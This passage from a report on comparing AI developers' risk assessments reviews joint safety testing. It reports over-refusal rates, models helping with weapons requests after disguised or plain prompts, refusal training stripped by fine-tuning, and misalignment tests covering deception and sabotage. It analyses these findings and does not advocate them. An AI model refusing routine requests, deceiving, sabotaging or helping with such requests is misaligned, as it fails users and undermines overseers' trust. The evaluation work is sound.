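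Developers can rarely swap real thresholds this easily. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers mostly use a level of capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, one of OpenAI's two conditions for its Critical level in cybersecurity concerns novel attacks on "hardened targets". A developer would learn little about whether a model meets that condition by testing it on a simulated network without defenders, however often the model succeeded. In such cases, each developer would have to explain in words whether its estimate would meet the other developer's threshold.

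Something like the invented disagreement occurred in the spring of 2026. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, and Axios reports that GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 publicly available. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws by itself. But each company was judging its own model, so the episode cannot show that Anthropic's procedure was stricter.

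### What developers know only about their own models

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, offer a way to describe how much less a developer knows about a downloaded model than about its own. They separate an outside tester's access to the model, information about the model, and time. They then define three levels:

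- At level 1, testers can prompt the model, including a version without refusal training, and receive minimal information.
- At level 2, they can also retrain the model on their own data, and they receive substantial information.
- At level 3, they can examine and change the model's internal activity, and they receive comprehensive information.

An open-weight model does not fit any of these levels. Testers get the deep access of level 3, which Charnock and colleagues say no outside tester had tried on a closed model. But testers may get less information than at level 1, where the developer discloses which dangerous topics it excluded from the training data and makes some statements about its own test results.

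| What is missing | What becomes harder to judge |
|---|---|
| Details of the training data | Which dangerous abilities the model may have learned, and whether it has seen the test questions |
| Checkpoints, or copies saved during training | How fast an ability was growing |
| The creator's test reports and transcripts | Whether a low score reflects a real limit or poor testing |
| The creator's deployment settings and agent software | What the complete system can do |
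| Details of filters and their known weaknesses | How much the safeguards reduce the risk |
| Records of internal use | How the model behaves over weeks of real work |

Access to the weights makes up for some of this. A developer can remove the refusal training, for example, to make its own version for capability tests, but it cannot recreate the records of internal use. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers draw on such experience when they report risks, including logs of misbehaviour, the permissions they gave the model and its contribution to research. The lack of these records probably matters most for sabotage and automated AI research, where the model's behaviour inside the company is central to the assessment.

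Missing information can also affect a verdict directly. The European Commission's code lets companies skip some work on a new model if it is similar to one they have already found acceptably safe. Companies may assume they know enough about their own models to make this comparison, but for another company's model they need all the information necessary for a full risk assessment, including the weights. The code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover gaps in their knowledge. A developer that applied the same principle to a common reference model might judge it more strictly just because another company built it.

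### An information file or an older model

Organizers could give every participant the same information file. Ideally, the model's creator would supply a summary of the training data, its test methods and results, and its recommended settings. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers can clearly reach level 2, so the information at that level would be a reasonable target. Organizers should also give every participant the same amount of time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, although outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week.

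A common file gives all participants the same information, but they would still know less about the reference model than about their own models. The creator might also choose flattering evidence. As with a written dossier, the exercise would not show which developers search hardest for information.

Alternatively, each developer could assess one of its own older models twice. One team would use everything the company knows, and another, whose members had never worked on the model, would use only what an outsider would have. The difference between their assessments estimates how much the missing information changes that developer's judgment. Here is an invented example on a danger scale from 0 to 100.

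| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Own older model, full information | 50 | 50 |
| Own older model, restricted information | 62 | 53 |
| Effect of missing information | +12 | +3 |
| Common reference model | 70 | 63 |
| Common reference model, after subtracting the effect | 58 | 60 |

Developer A rates the reference model 7 points higher than Developer B does, mainly because A adds a larger margin for what it doesn't know. After the correction, A's rating is slightly lower than B's, so the 7-point gap doesn't show that A is stricter, contrary to what most people would conclude.

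The correction depends on the strong assumption that missing information has the same effect on the reference model as on an older model from a different company. Staff may also remember the original verdict. The developer's procedure has probably changed since that verdict, so the developer could not reuse it as the full-information result and would have to run two additional assessments.

The information file is the better default, because the exercise is meant to compare developers. Assessing an older model is worth the extra effort if someone wants to know how well a developer's verdict on the reference model predicts its verdict on its own next model.

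### Comparing verdicts on different scales

Under the European Commission's code, a company may express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a combination of probability and impact, or as numerical ranges. If organizers assigned a number to each of these verdicts, the numbers would partly reflect the organizers' own judgment, because they would first have to decide, for example, how Meta's "moderate" with safeguards compares with OpenAI's "High" without them.

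Even a clear label does not determine what a company will do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections, despite the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release even though its policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI would seem more cautious than Anthropic if we compared their labels, but less cautious if we compared their release decisions.

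Organizers can keep each developer's original label and add the same practical questions for everyone:

- Would you release this system exactly as described?
- If not, which protections would you add, and who would get access?
- Would you let your own staff use it without those protections?
- Would you publish the weights?
- What is the smallest change in the system's abilities that would change your answers?

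Developers A and B could answer these questions without sharing a scale, and their answers would show that only B wants to restrict access. Organizers should not turn the answers into a score, because if one company demands identity checks and another demands closer monitoring, neither is obviously stricter. Developers should also describe protections by what they achieve, such as blocking 95% of a given set of malicious requests, because one company's "monitoring" may be much weaker than another's.

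Some industries use a single number. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers that estimate probabilities can report them, preferably as ranges. Organizers should not require other developers to make up estimates, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on.

Some frameworks also weigh benefits against risks in release decisions. Two developers might see the same danger in a system but decide differently because only one expects it to help defenders find security flaws. Organizers could ask each developer for a decision based on risk alone, then ask whether any expected benefit would change it.

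## What shared tests of AI models have found so far

No published exercise seems to have had several developers run their full risk assessments on the same model, through to a verdict. Since 2024, however, government institutes and companies have tried parts of this. The results show that assessors can easily get different numbers from the same model, and they reveal some of the reasons.

### Three institutes and one open-weight model

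In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. To learn about the process of joint testing, the institutes chose public tests that had little to do with danger and on which the best models already scored near the maximum.

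The US, UK and Singapore institutes all ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore institutes used the same examples. But Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was output parsing, the way a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. A correct answer counts as wrong if it isn't in the format the program was written to read. The other was the limit on the length of the model's reasoning, since a model that reaches the limit may never state its answer.

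After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its setup had therefore caused over 60% of the answers it first counted as wrong. If the institutes had applied a 90% threshold, the setup errors alone would have put Singapore's score below it.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the scores differed for another reason.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
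|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The US institute had spent more time improving its prompts, so the gap reflects elicitation, not a mistake. The setups differ in several ways, so the scores do not show how much each choice contributed.

An exercise for AI developers should remove errors like the one in mathematics before anyone interprets the results, but keep differences in elicitation like those in reading. The two can look alike to someone who sees only the scores. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 6.5 points in mathematics and 9.4 in reading, and the institutes could explain both gaps because they had recorded their settings and looked at each other's transcripts. They also discussed registering methods in advance and reporting a range of scores for several prompting strategies.

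The pilot covered only raw scores and some elicitation. The institutes did not discuss who might misuse the model or whether it was too dangerous to release.

### Two institutes with different tests

A month later, the US and UK institutes published findings from their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. This time each institute ran its own tests, but both compared o1 with the same four older models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The table gives the results from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute.

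| Test | o1 | Best of the older models |
|---|---|---|
| US, 40 public cyber challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK, "apprentice" level cyber challenges | 36% | 46% |
| US, improving machine learning models | 48% | 49% |
| UK, software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK, general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

o1 scored ten points higher than the older models on the American institute's cybersecurity tests and ten points lower on the British institute's. Someone who saw only one institute's results could easily have misjudged whether o1 was an advance.

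Neither gap is strong evidence, though. Ten points in the American tests correspond to four challenges out of 40. Three of the challenges that o1 solved and no older model did were about cryptography, so its lead may depend on how much cryptography a test contains. The British score covers only the challenges at one level of difficulty, from a set of 47. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adapted their agent software to compensate, and one may have done so more successfully than the other.

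The institutes agreed that, overall, o1 performed about as well as the older models, except for its additional ability in cryptography. They judged the models relative to each other and didn't apply a danger threshold. Only the US institute published its biology findings, so the institutes' results in that area can't be compared.

### Which settings changed the results of AI agents

The institutes' network held a second joint exercise in February 2025 and then a third on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third as the network's largest so far, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission.

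In the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. The models had to solve "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The puzzles came from Cybench, a set of 40 at professional level, and Intercode, a set of 79 that proved much easier.

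All the testers started from the same settings. Each model made ten attempts at every puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was 0.7. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Intercode instead of Cybench | From 10.5% to 67.5% for E, and from 8.2% to 56.5% for F |
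| Temperature of 1.15 instead of 0.55 | E's Intercode score fell by about 39%, while F's changed little |
| Prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning | On Intercode, E fell to 62–63% and F to 51–56% |
| No Python tool, or no command-line tool | Slightly lower |
| 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost none |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

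The choice of puzzles mattered most by far. Seah and colleagues analyzed all the runs statistically and found no significant effect of the prompts or the missing tools, though with only two models and wide margins of error, they could have missed moderate effects. In the 2024 reading test, the institute that asked for step-by-step reasoning got the highest score, but similar instructions seemed to lower these agents' scores a little, if they had any effect.

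The detailed data show that temperature affected only Model E, although the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, attributes the effect to Model F. Seah and colleagues suspect that the models' other settings explain why only Model E was affected. Two additional limits stopped Model F, but not Model E, from choosing very unlikely tokens, so the same temperature allowed much more randomness in Model E.

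A setting that affects only one model can change the ranking. Model E normally led Model F by about 11 points on Intercode. If E scored about 67% at a low temperature, a 39% fall would bring it to about 41%, well below F. Two developers that each used one fixed temperature for all models could therefore disagree about which of the two is better at hacking. Their scores would also differ more for E than for F, so a single correction for a strict or lenient developer could not resolve the disagreement.

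The token limit results show why testers shouldn't guess the cause of a low score. Doubling the limit barely helped Model E on Cybench, even though E had used up all its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. This was because E mostly repeated itself, and in 55% of its attempts its reasoning was nearly the same from one step to the next. Model F tended to give up instead, doing so in about 40% of its failed attempts. Seah and colleagues add that a low limit might hold back a more capable model, so testers should check this for each generation of models.

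Removing a tool hurt performance less than one might expect, because the models found ways around it. Without the command-line tool, for example, they ran the same commands from inside Python. But the workarounds could take many more tokens. When the testers removed the Python tool on Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. A developer with a small computing budget per attempt might therefore have recorded some of the testers' successes as failures.

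A model's score also depends on how the developer counts successes. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. A developer that counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts will report a much higher score than one that averages the attempts.

### Faulty tests and unreliable graders

Some of the failures in the agent exercise had little to do with the models. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the model had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser but was unreachable from the test environment. Both models failed that puzzle every time.

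A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, and many of the attempts would probably have failed anyway. At the upper limit, if every affected attempt had succeeded, the scores in the table would have risen to about 74% for F and about 72% for E, reversing their order. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to exclude tasks that repeatedly fail for technical reasons.

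Singapore led the other part of the exercise, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and then people graded it. The two AI graders disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. A developer that relies on an AI grader could therefore consider an agent safer than a developer that uses human graders would.

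Human graders also needed common definitions. For example, they had to decide whether it is wrong for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. That decision determined whether an agent that completed the task passed or failed the test. Analysts in the ammonia exercise had a similar dispute because they used "catastrophic rupture" to mean different events.

Graders who agree on a score may still disagree about its meaning. On tasks involving sensitive information, one agent's rate of safe behaviour was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results doubts that the agent was better at recognising the danger in Farsi. It thinks the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects the safety advantage to disappear as models get better at the language. Another assessor could have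 read the same score as a sign of effective safeguards.

The institutes chose to focus on methods in this exercise and shared most of their tests and settings, so they learned a lot about how sensitive scores are. They learned little about how much independent assessors would have differed if each had designed its own assessment.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment and safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

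Each company also reported results for its own models, so the exercise provides all four combinations needed to compare two developers, with each developer's tests run on its own models and on its rival's. The exercise lacks verdicts, because the companies mostly reported how often models behaved badly in artificial situations.

The table compares OpenAI's findings with those in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report.

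| Model and behaviour | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3, harmful requests | Resisted most attempts to get around its training | Among the least willing to help |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, harmful requests | Easier to manipulate than the reasoning models | Much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
| o4-mini, harmful requests | Resisted most attempts, like o3 | Much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
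| o3 and Opus 4, deception and other misalignment | o3 among the two best models, Opus 4 weaker when it reasoned first | o3 better than Opus 4 on most measures |
| Claude models, refusals | Refused up to 70% of factual questions | Sonnet 4 refused inappropriately in under 1% of cases |
| o3, refusals | Refused far fewer factual questions than the Claude models | Highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% |

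The companies agreed about o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They also agreed that o3 did better than Opus 4 in tests of misalignment, so a competitor's model beat Anthropic's most capable one in Anthropic's own tests. That is some evidence that companies don't design tests to favor their own models, although both knew the results would be public.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests seem to give conflicting results for o4-mini. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. o4-mini usually still refused to answer. Anthropic used long simulated conversations, often with background instructions that gave the model a lot of freedom. In these conversations, o4-mini gave detailed help with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

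Both results can be right, because a model may have learned to recognize well-known tricks without learning to refuse a patient user who asks plainly. But a developer that ran only OpenAI's test would probably have considered o4-mini's refusal training strong, while one that ran only Anthropic's would have considered it weak.

The findings on refusals also appear to conflict because the two companies tested different things. OpenAI asked for facts such as people's birth dates and did not allow the models to search the web. The Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models usually answered and made more mistakes. In one of the two factual tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to guess. Anthropic looked at refusals in extreme simulated situations. A summary that rated each model's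 "tendency to refuse" would have made these findings seem contradictory.

### Why the companies advised against direct comparison

Both companies warned that their results were not directly comparable, and OpenAI gave concrete reasons. Its automatic grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about Claude. In one example, a landlord who wanted to discriminate against tenants asked for help wording rejections. The grader passed Sonnet 4's outright refusal but failed Opus 4's response, which explained how to choose tenants by lawful criteria. After reading many transcripts, OpenAI concluded that such errors explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test.

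A grader that suits its developer's own models can make another company's model look worse than it is. This matters for any exercise with a common reference model, because each developer will have tuned its tools to its own models. Developers would need to read a sample of transcripts by hand, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI had also built many of the tests to find weaknesses in its own models. People had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. This probably favoured Claude, which did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had developed most of its 13 scenarios for deceptive behaviour using its smaller reasoning models. It ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models. However, Claude may have weaknesses that scenarios built around it would have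 exposed.

Differences between the products also made the models harder to compare. OpenAI's models accept a special type of instruction from the software developer, which Claude lacks, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. Including it in a test where the model had to tutor students without revealing the answers raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Leaving these instructions out made the comparison fairer, but less like how businesses use OpenAI's models.

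Anthropic's caveats mostly concern possible bias against OpenAI's models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the results. Most of its tests also gave the models tools through plain text, which OpenAI does not recommend for its models and which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required Anthropic to write the beginning of a model's answer, a feature that OpenAI does not offer to outsiders.

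Anthropic came closest to an overall judgment, saying it was "not acutely concerned" about catastrophic misalignment in any of the models but somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in all of them except o3. OpenAI explicitly avoided estimating real-world likelihoods or modelling threats in full. The exercise therefore shows how the companies' tests differ, but not whether either company would have required stronger safeguards than the other for the same model.

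OpenAI found it fairly straightforward to run another company's tests or models, so this does not seem to be the main obstacle, though OpenAI thought more standardized software would help. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that comparing findings is useful because there are too many possible scenarios for any single team to explore.

Anthropic later ran automatically generated tests on 16 models from various developers. The four tests covered behaviours such as sabotage and encouraging a user's delusions. For each model and behaviour, Anthropic generated three sets of 100 conversations, about 19,000 conversations in total, and reported how much the results varied between the sets. This repetition is worth copying because it shows how much of a difference between models' results could be due to chance. But all the models were given one company's tests, so the results don't show how companies'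 procedures differ.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, after studying how dangerous a capable attacker could make it through further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, as reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

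The researchers compared these versions with OpenAI's own o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The study is therefore an early example of a frontier developer running its own dangerous-capability tests on several models that anyone else could have tested.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but often only slightly. On questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model but lower than human experts. It clearly led the other open-weight models on only one test, which asked about errors in unpublished protocols.

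SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this part of the study.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, the change was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. They say this many tries might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

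"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, although the study does not make a final determination of risk.

OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, since equal treatment would most likely have narrowed or reversed its lead. But it makes the scores a poor estimate of how dangerous the Chinese models were. Wallace and colleagues explain that they lacked the capacity to retrain every model, which suggests that developers in a larger exercise might also put less effort into models they did not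 build.

The conclusion also depends on the judgments that o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold, which made it a reassuring point of comparison, and that added risk matters more than usual for an open-weight model. Another developer might not share these judgments. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, under this approach, a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a high level. A developer that looked only at the absolute level of risk might have reached a different decision from the same scores.

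OpenAI also sought outside feedback. It thanks METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang in particular, but the paper does not include their comments, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed with the conclusion or which parts of the method they questioned. OpenAI did not publish a verdict on the three Chinese models, even though it had run many of the necessary tests.

### Second opinions on a developer's verdict

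An outside organization has reviewed at least one developer's risk assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

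Such a review covers later stages of an assessment that the joint tests left out, such as how an accident might happen and how confident anyone can be that it won't. But a reviewer who starts from the developer's report sees the developer's choice of risks and evidence first, so agreement between the reviewer and the developer is weaker evidence than agreement between two assessors who worked separately.

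METR may soon be able to work more independently. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), METR has reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the past year, and a METR team has started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

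This approach could also help to compare developers. If METR had similar access at several companies, it would assess their different models with one procedure, whereas a common reference model has developers apply their different procedures to one model. A difference between METR's verdicts on two companies' models would then mostly reflect the models. If METR and a company reached different verdicts on the same model, the difference would reflect their procedures. Unequal access across companies would make both comparisons harder to interpret.

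### Overlapping assessments in 2026

Several organizations have also assessed the same open-weight models without setting out to compare their methods. In 2026, CAISI, AISI and SaferAI all tested GLM-5.2, and AISI and SaferAI put it some months behind leading closed models.

These estimates are broadly consistent, but they measure a lag, not how dangerous a model is. None of the three organizations is a developer, so none had to apply a company's threshold or decide whether to release a model.

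AISI and CAISI published a joint conclusion about Kimi K3, so readers cannot tell whether the two institutes disagreed. To learn how much their procedures differ, the institutes would have to write down separate conclusions before discussing them.

Developers may soon test each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies came close to an agreement in 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies' plans for a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

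## What differences in the results reveal

If several developers complete all eight stages of an assessment for the same reference cases and reach different verdicts, comparing their answers stage by stage on one case shows where they disagree. Comparing their ratings of several systems shows whether one developer is generally stricter than another, which helps outsiders interpret what that developer says about its own models.

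### The stage at which two developers part

Organizers should begin with the first stage at which two developers' answers differ, since later differences may be caused by it. If one developer gets a model to complete 6 of 10 attacks and another gets it to complete 2, their estimates of harm will probably differ too, even if they share a threat model.

Knowing the stage narrows down the cause but usually leaves at least two explanations.

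| First difference | Possible explanations | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | One developer overlooked a risk, or considered and dismissed it | Ask for its reasons |
| Raw scores | The tests differ, or the developers graded similar answers differently | Have each grade the other's transcripts |
| Best elicited ability | One has better prompts and tools, or allowed more attempts | Repeat the test with the other's setup |
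| Likelihood or uplift | They imagine different attackers, or expect different results from the same attacker | Prescribe one attacker for both |
| Threshold verdict | One has a higher threshold, or they read similar wording differently | Apply each threshold to both estimates |
| Safeguards required | They accept different amounts of risk, or disagree about how well safeguards work | Ask how much risk each safeguard removes |

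When two developers elicit different levels of ability from the same model, the results can show which developer was closer to the truth. Both are trying to measure the most the model can do, so the higher score shows that the lower one was an underestimate, provided the model really did the task and had not seen the answers. At most other stages, organizers can see that developers disagree but not who is right.

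Developers may often diverge at the fifth stage, where they turn test results into an estimate of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to do this, so two careful teams could easily use different methods.

At the next stage, vague wording can lead developers who have agreed on everything so far to different conclusions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes company thresholds because they often leave it unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Suppose two developers both conclude that a model would help an expert attack a well-protected target but would not help a novice. One could decide that the model has reached its threshold for such attacks, and the other that it has not.

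The same paper criticizes most frameworks for comparing new models with existing AI models, because people may gradually come to accept growing danger. Repeating the exercise could reveal this. If a developer judged an unchanged reference model more leniently each year while the model's test results stayed the same, a change in the developer's point of comparison would be a likely cause.

Published frameworks suggest that companies are weak at different stages. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies between 4% and 41% for risk modelling, which covers how a model's abilities could lead to harm. The company that scored highest on risk modelling got 0% for setting numerical thresholds. These scores are for written commitments, but they are a reason to expect that no single stage will explain every disagreement.

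The first difference between two developers' results also does not always explain why their verdicts differ. Organizers can test whether it does by giving one developer the other's result from that stage and asking it to redo the later stages. If its verdict stays the same, they need to examine later stages. Several differences may contribute to one gap. In the earlier example of two developers with identical test scores, one expected ten times as many severe attacks as the other. It thought attackers were twice as likely to get into a suitable target and five times as likely to then get past the defenders and cause severe damage. The disagreement about defenders and damage accounts for 70% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, so the organizers should investigate it first.

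Developers can also agree on a verdict for incompatible reasons. Suppose one finds that a model succeeds in 60% of attacks and expects 10 attackers, while another finds a success rate of 20% and expects 30 attackers. Both expect six successful attacks, but they would disagree if a reference case fixed the number of attackers. Organizers should therefore compare each stage of the assessments even when the verdicts match.

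When the Basel Committee tried this kind of diagnosis in 2013, it could apply its common calculation to only nine of the 17 banks, because five had submitted ten-day results instead of one-day results and three used random simulations that could not supply a historical series. Organizers of an AI exercise should agree on the format of intermediate results before testing starts.

The Committee also tested its suspicion that the incremental risk charge might vary so much because banks calculate it at a higher confidence level than value at risk. When banks recalculated the charge for their largest diversified portfolio at the lower level, the results were not materially different, so the confidence level was probably not a major cause. Plausible explanations for differences between AI developers' risk assessments should be tested in the same way.

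### Ratings of several systems

Results from a single reference system cannot show whether a developer is strict in general or only about that system. Suppose three developers, A, B and C (unrelated to those in earlier examples), estimate the yearly probability that each of three reference systems contributes to a specified severe harm. The table gives the base-10 logarithms of their estimates. A rating of −5 means a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and −4 means 1 in 10,000.

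| Developer | R1 | R2 | R3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| B | −6 | −5 | −4 | −5 |
| C | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Mean | −5.33 | −4.67 | −4 | −4.67 |

A simple model splits each rating into four parts, much like the regression that Firestone and Rezende used for banks:

y(i, j) = μ + d(i) + s(j) + e(i, j)

Here y(i, j) is developer i's rating of system j, and μ is the mean of all the ratings, −4.67. The developer offset d(i) is developer i's mean rating minus μ, which is +0.67 for A and −0.33 for both B and C. The system effect s(j) is system j's mean rating minus μ, which is −0.67 for R1, 0 for R2 and +0.67 for R3. The remainder e(i, j) is what is left of the rating after subtracting the other three parts.

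B and C have the same offset, but B rates every system exactly ten times lower than A does, so it agrees with A about how much more dangerous each system is than the one before. C gives all three systems the same rating. Its remainders are +0.67 for R1 and −0.67 for R3, so it rates R1 almost five times higher than the model predicts and R3 almost five times lower.

A and B agree perfectly about the spacing of the systems, but they also have remainders, −0.33 for R1 and +0.33 for R3, only because C's flat ratings pull the system means closer together. With so few developers, one unusual participant can distort everyone's results, so organizers should also compare developers in pairs.

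A slightly richer model gives each developer a sensitivity b(i), which measures how strongly its ratings respond to differences between systems:

y(i, j) = μ + d(i) + b(i) × s(j) + e(i, j)

This model fits the table exactly when sensitivity is 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C. Real ratings are noisy, so three systems are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, but even a rough estimate would distinguish B from C, which the offset cannot do.

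The stages can help explain why C rated all three systems the same. If C's test scores were also the same, its tests may have been too easy or too hard to distinguish the systems. If the scores differed, C may believe that an AI system's ability hardly matters, perhaps because attackers mainly lack materials, or it may give every unfamiliar system the same cautious rating.

A low offset does not necessarily make a developer lenient in practice. Suppose A requires stronger protections at −3.5 and B at −4.5. Both would then require them only for R3, because B's lower threshold cancels out its lower estimates. Organizers should report the offset in estimates separately from any difference in verdicts.

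### A developer's rating of its own model

The reference ratings help most when a developer publishes a rating of a new model that no one else has assessed. Suppose B rates its new model −6, the same as it rates R1, and A rates its own new model −5, the same as it rates R1. Each developer considers its model as dangerous as R1, so the ratings give no reason to think that either model is safer. Without the R1 ratings, B's model would appear ten times less dangerous than A's.

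A rating between two reference systems needs a little arithmetic. If B rates another of its models −4.5, that model's position between R1 and R3 on B's scale is:

(−4.5 − (−6)) / (−4 − (−6)) = 0.75

The model is three quarters of the way from R1 to R3. The same position on A's scale is −5 + 0.75 × 2 = −3.5, which estimates how A would have rated the model.

This does not work for C, because C rated all three references −5 and the formula would divide by zero. If C also rates its own model −5, that model could be anywhere from −5 to −3 on A's scale, a hundredfold range.

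The method also gives less information about models outside the range of the references. If B rated a model −3, outsiders would know that B considers it more dangerous than R3. They could estimate that A would rate it −2 only by assuming that the tenfold gap continues above R3. This would be a common problem if all the references were open-weight models, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the models that developers are assessing.

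### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers developed this way of correcting ratings because people use words such as "good" and "a lot" differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes surveys that asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002 how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Mexican respondents reported less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently voted out the ruling party in a free election.

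The respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win and has promised to address the problem. Another, Moses, cannot vote, thinks no one in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Short descriptions used in this way are called anchoring vignettes, and they play the same role as R1, R2 and R3.

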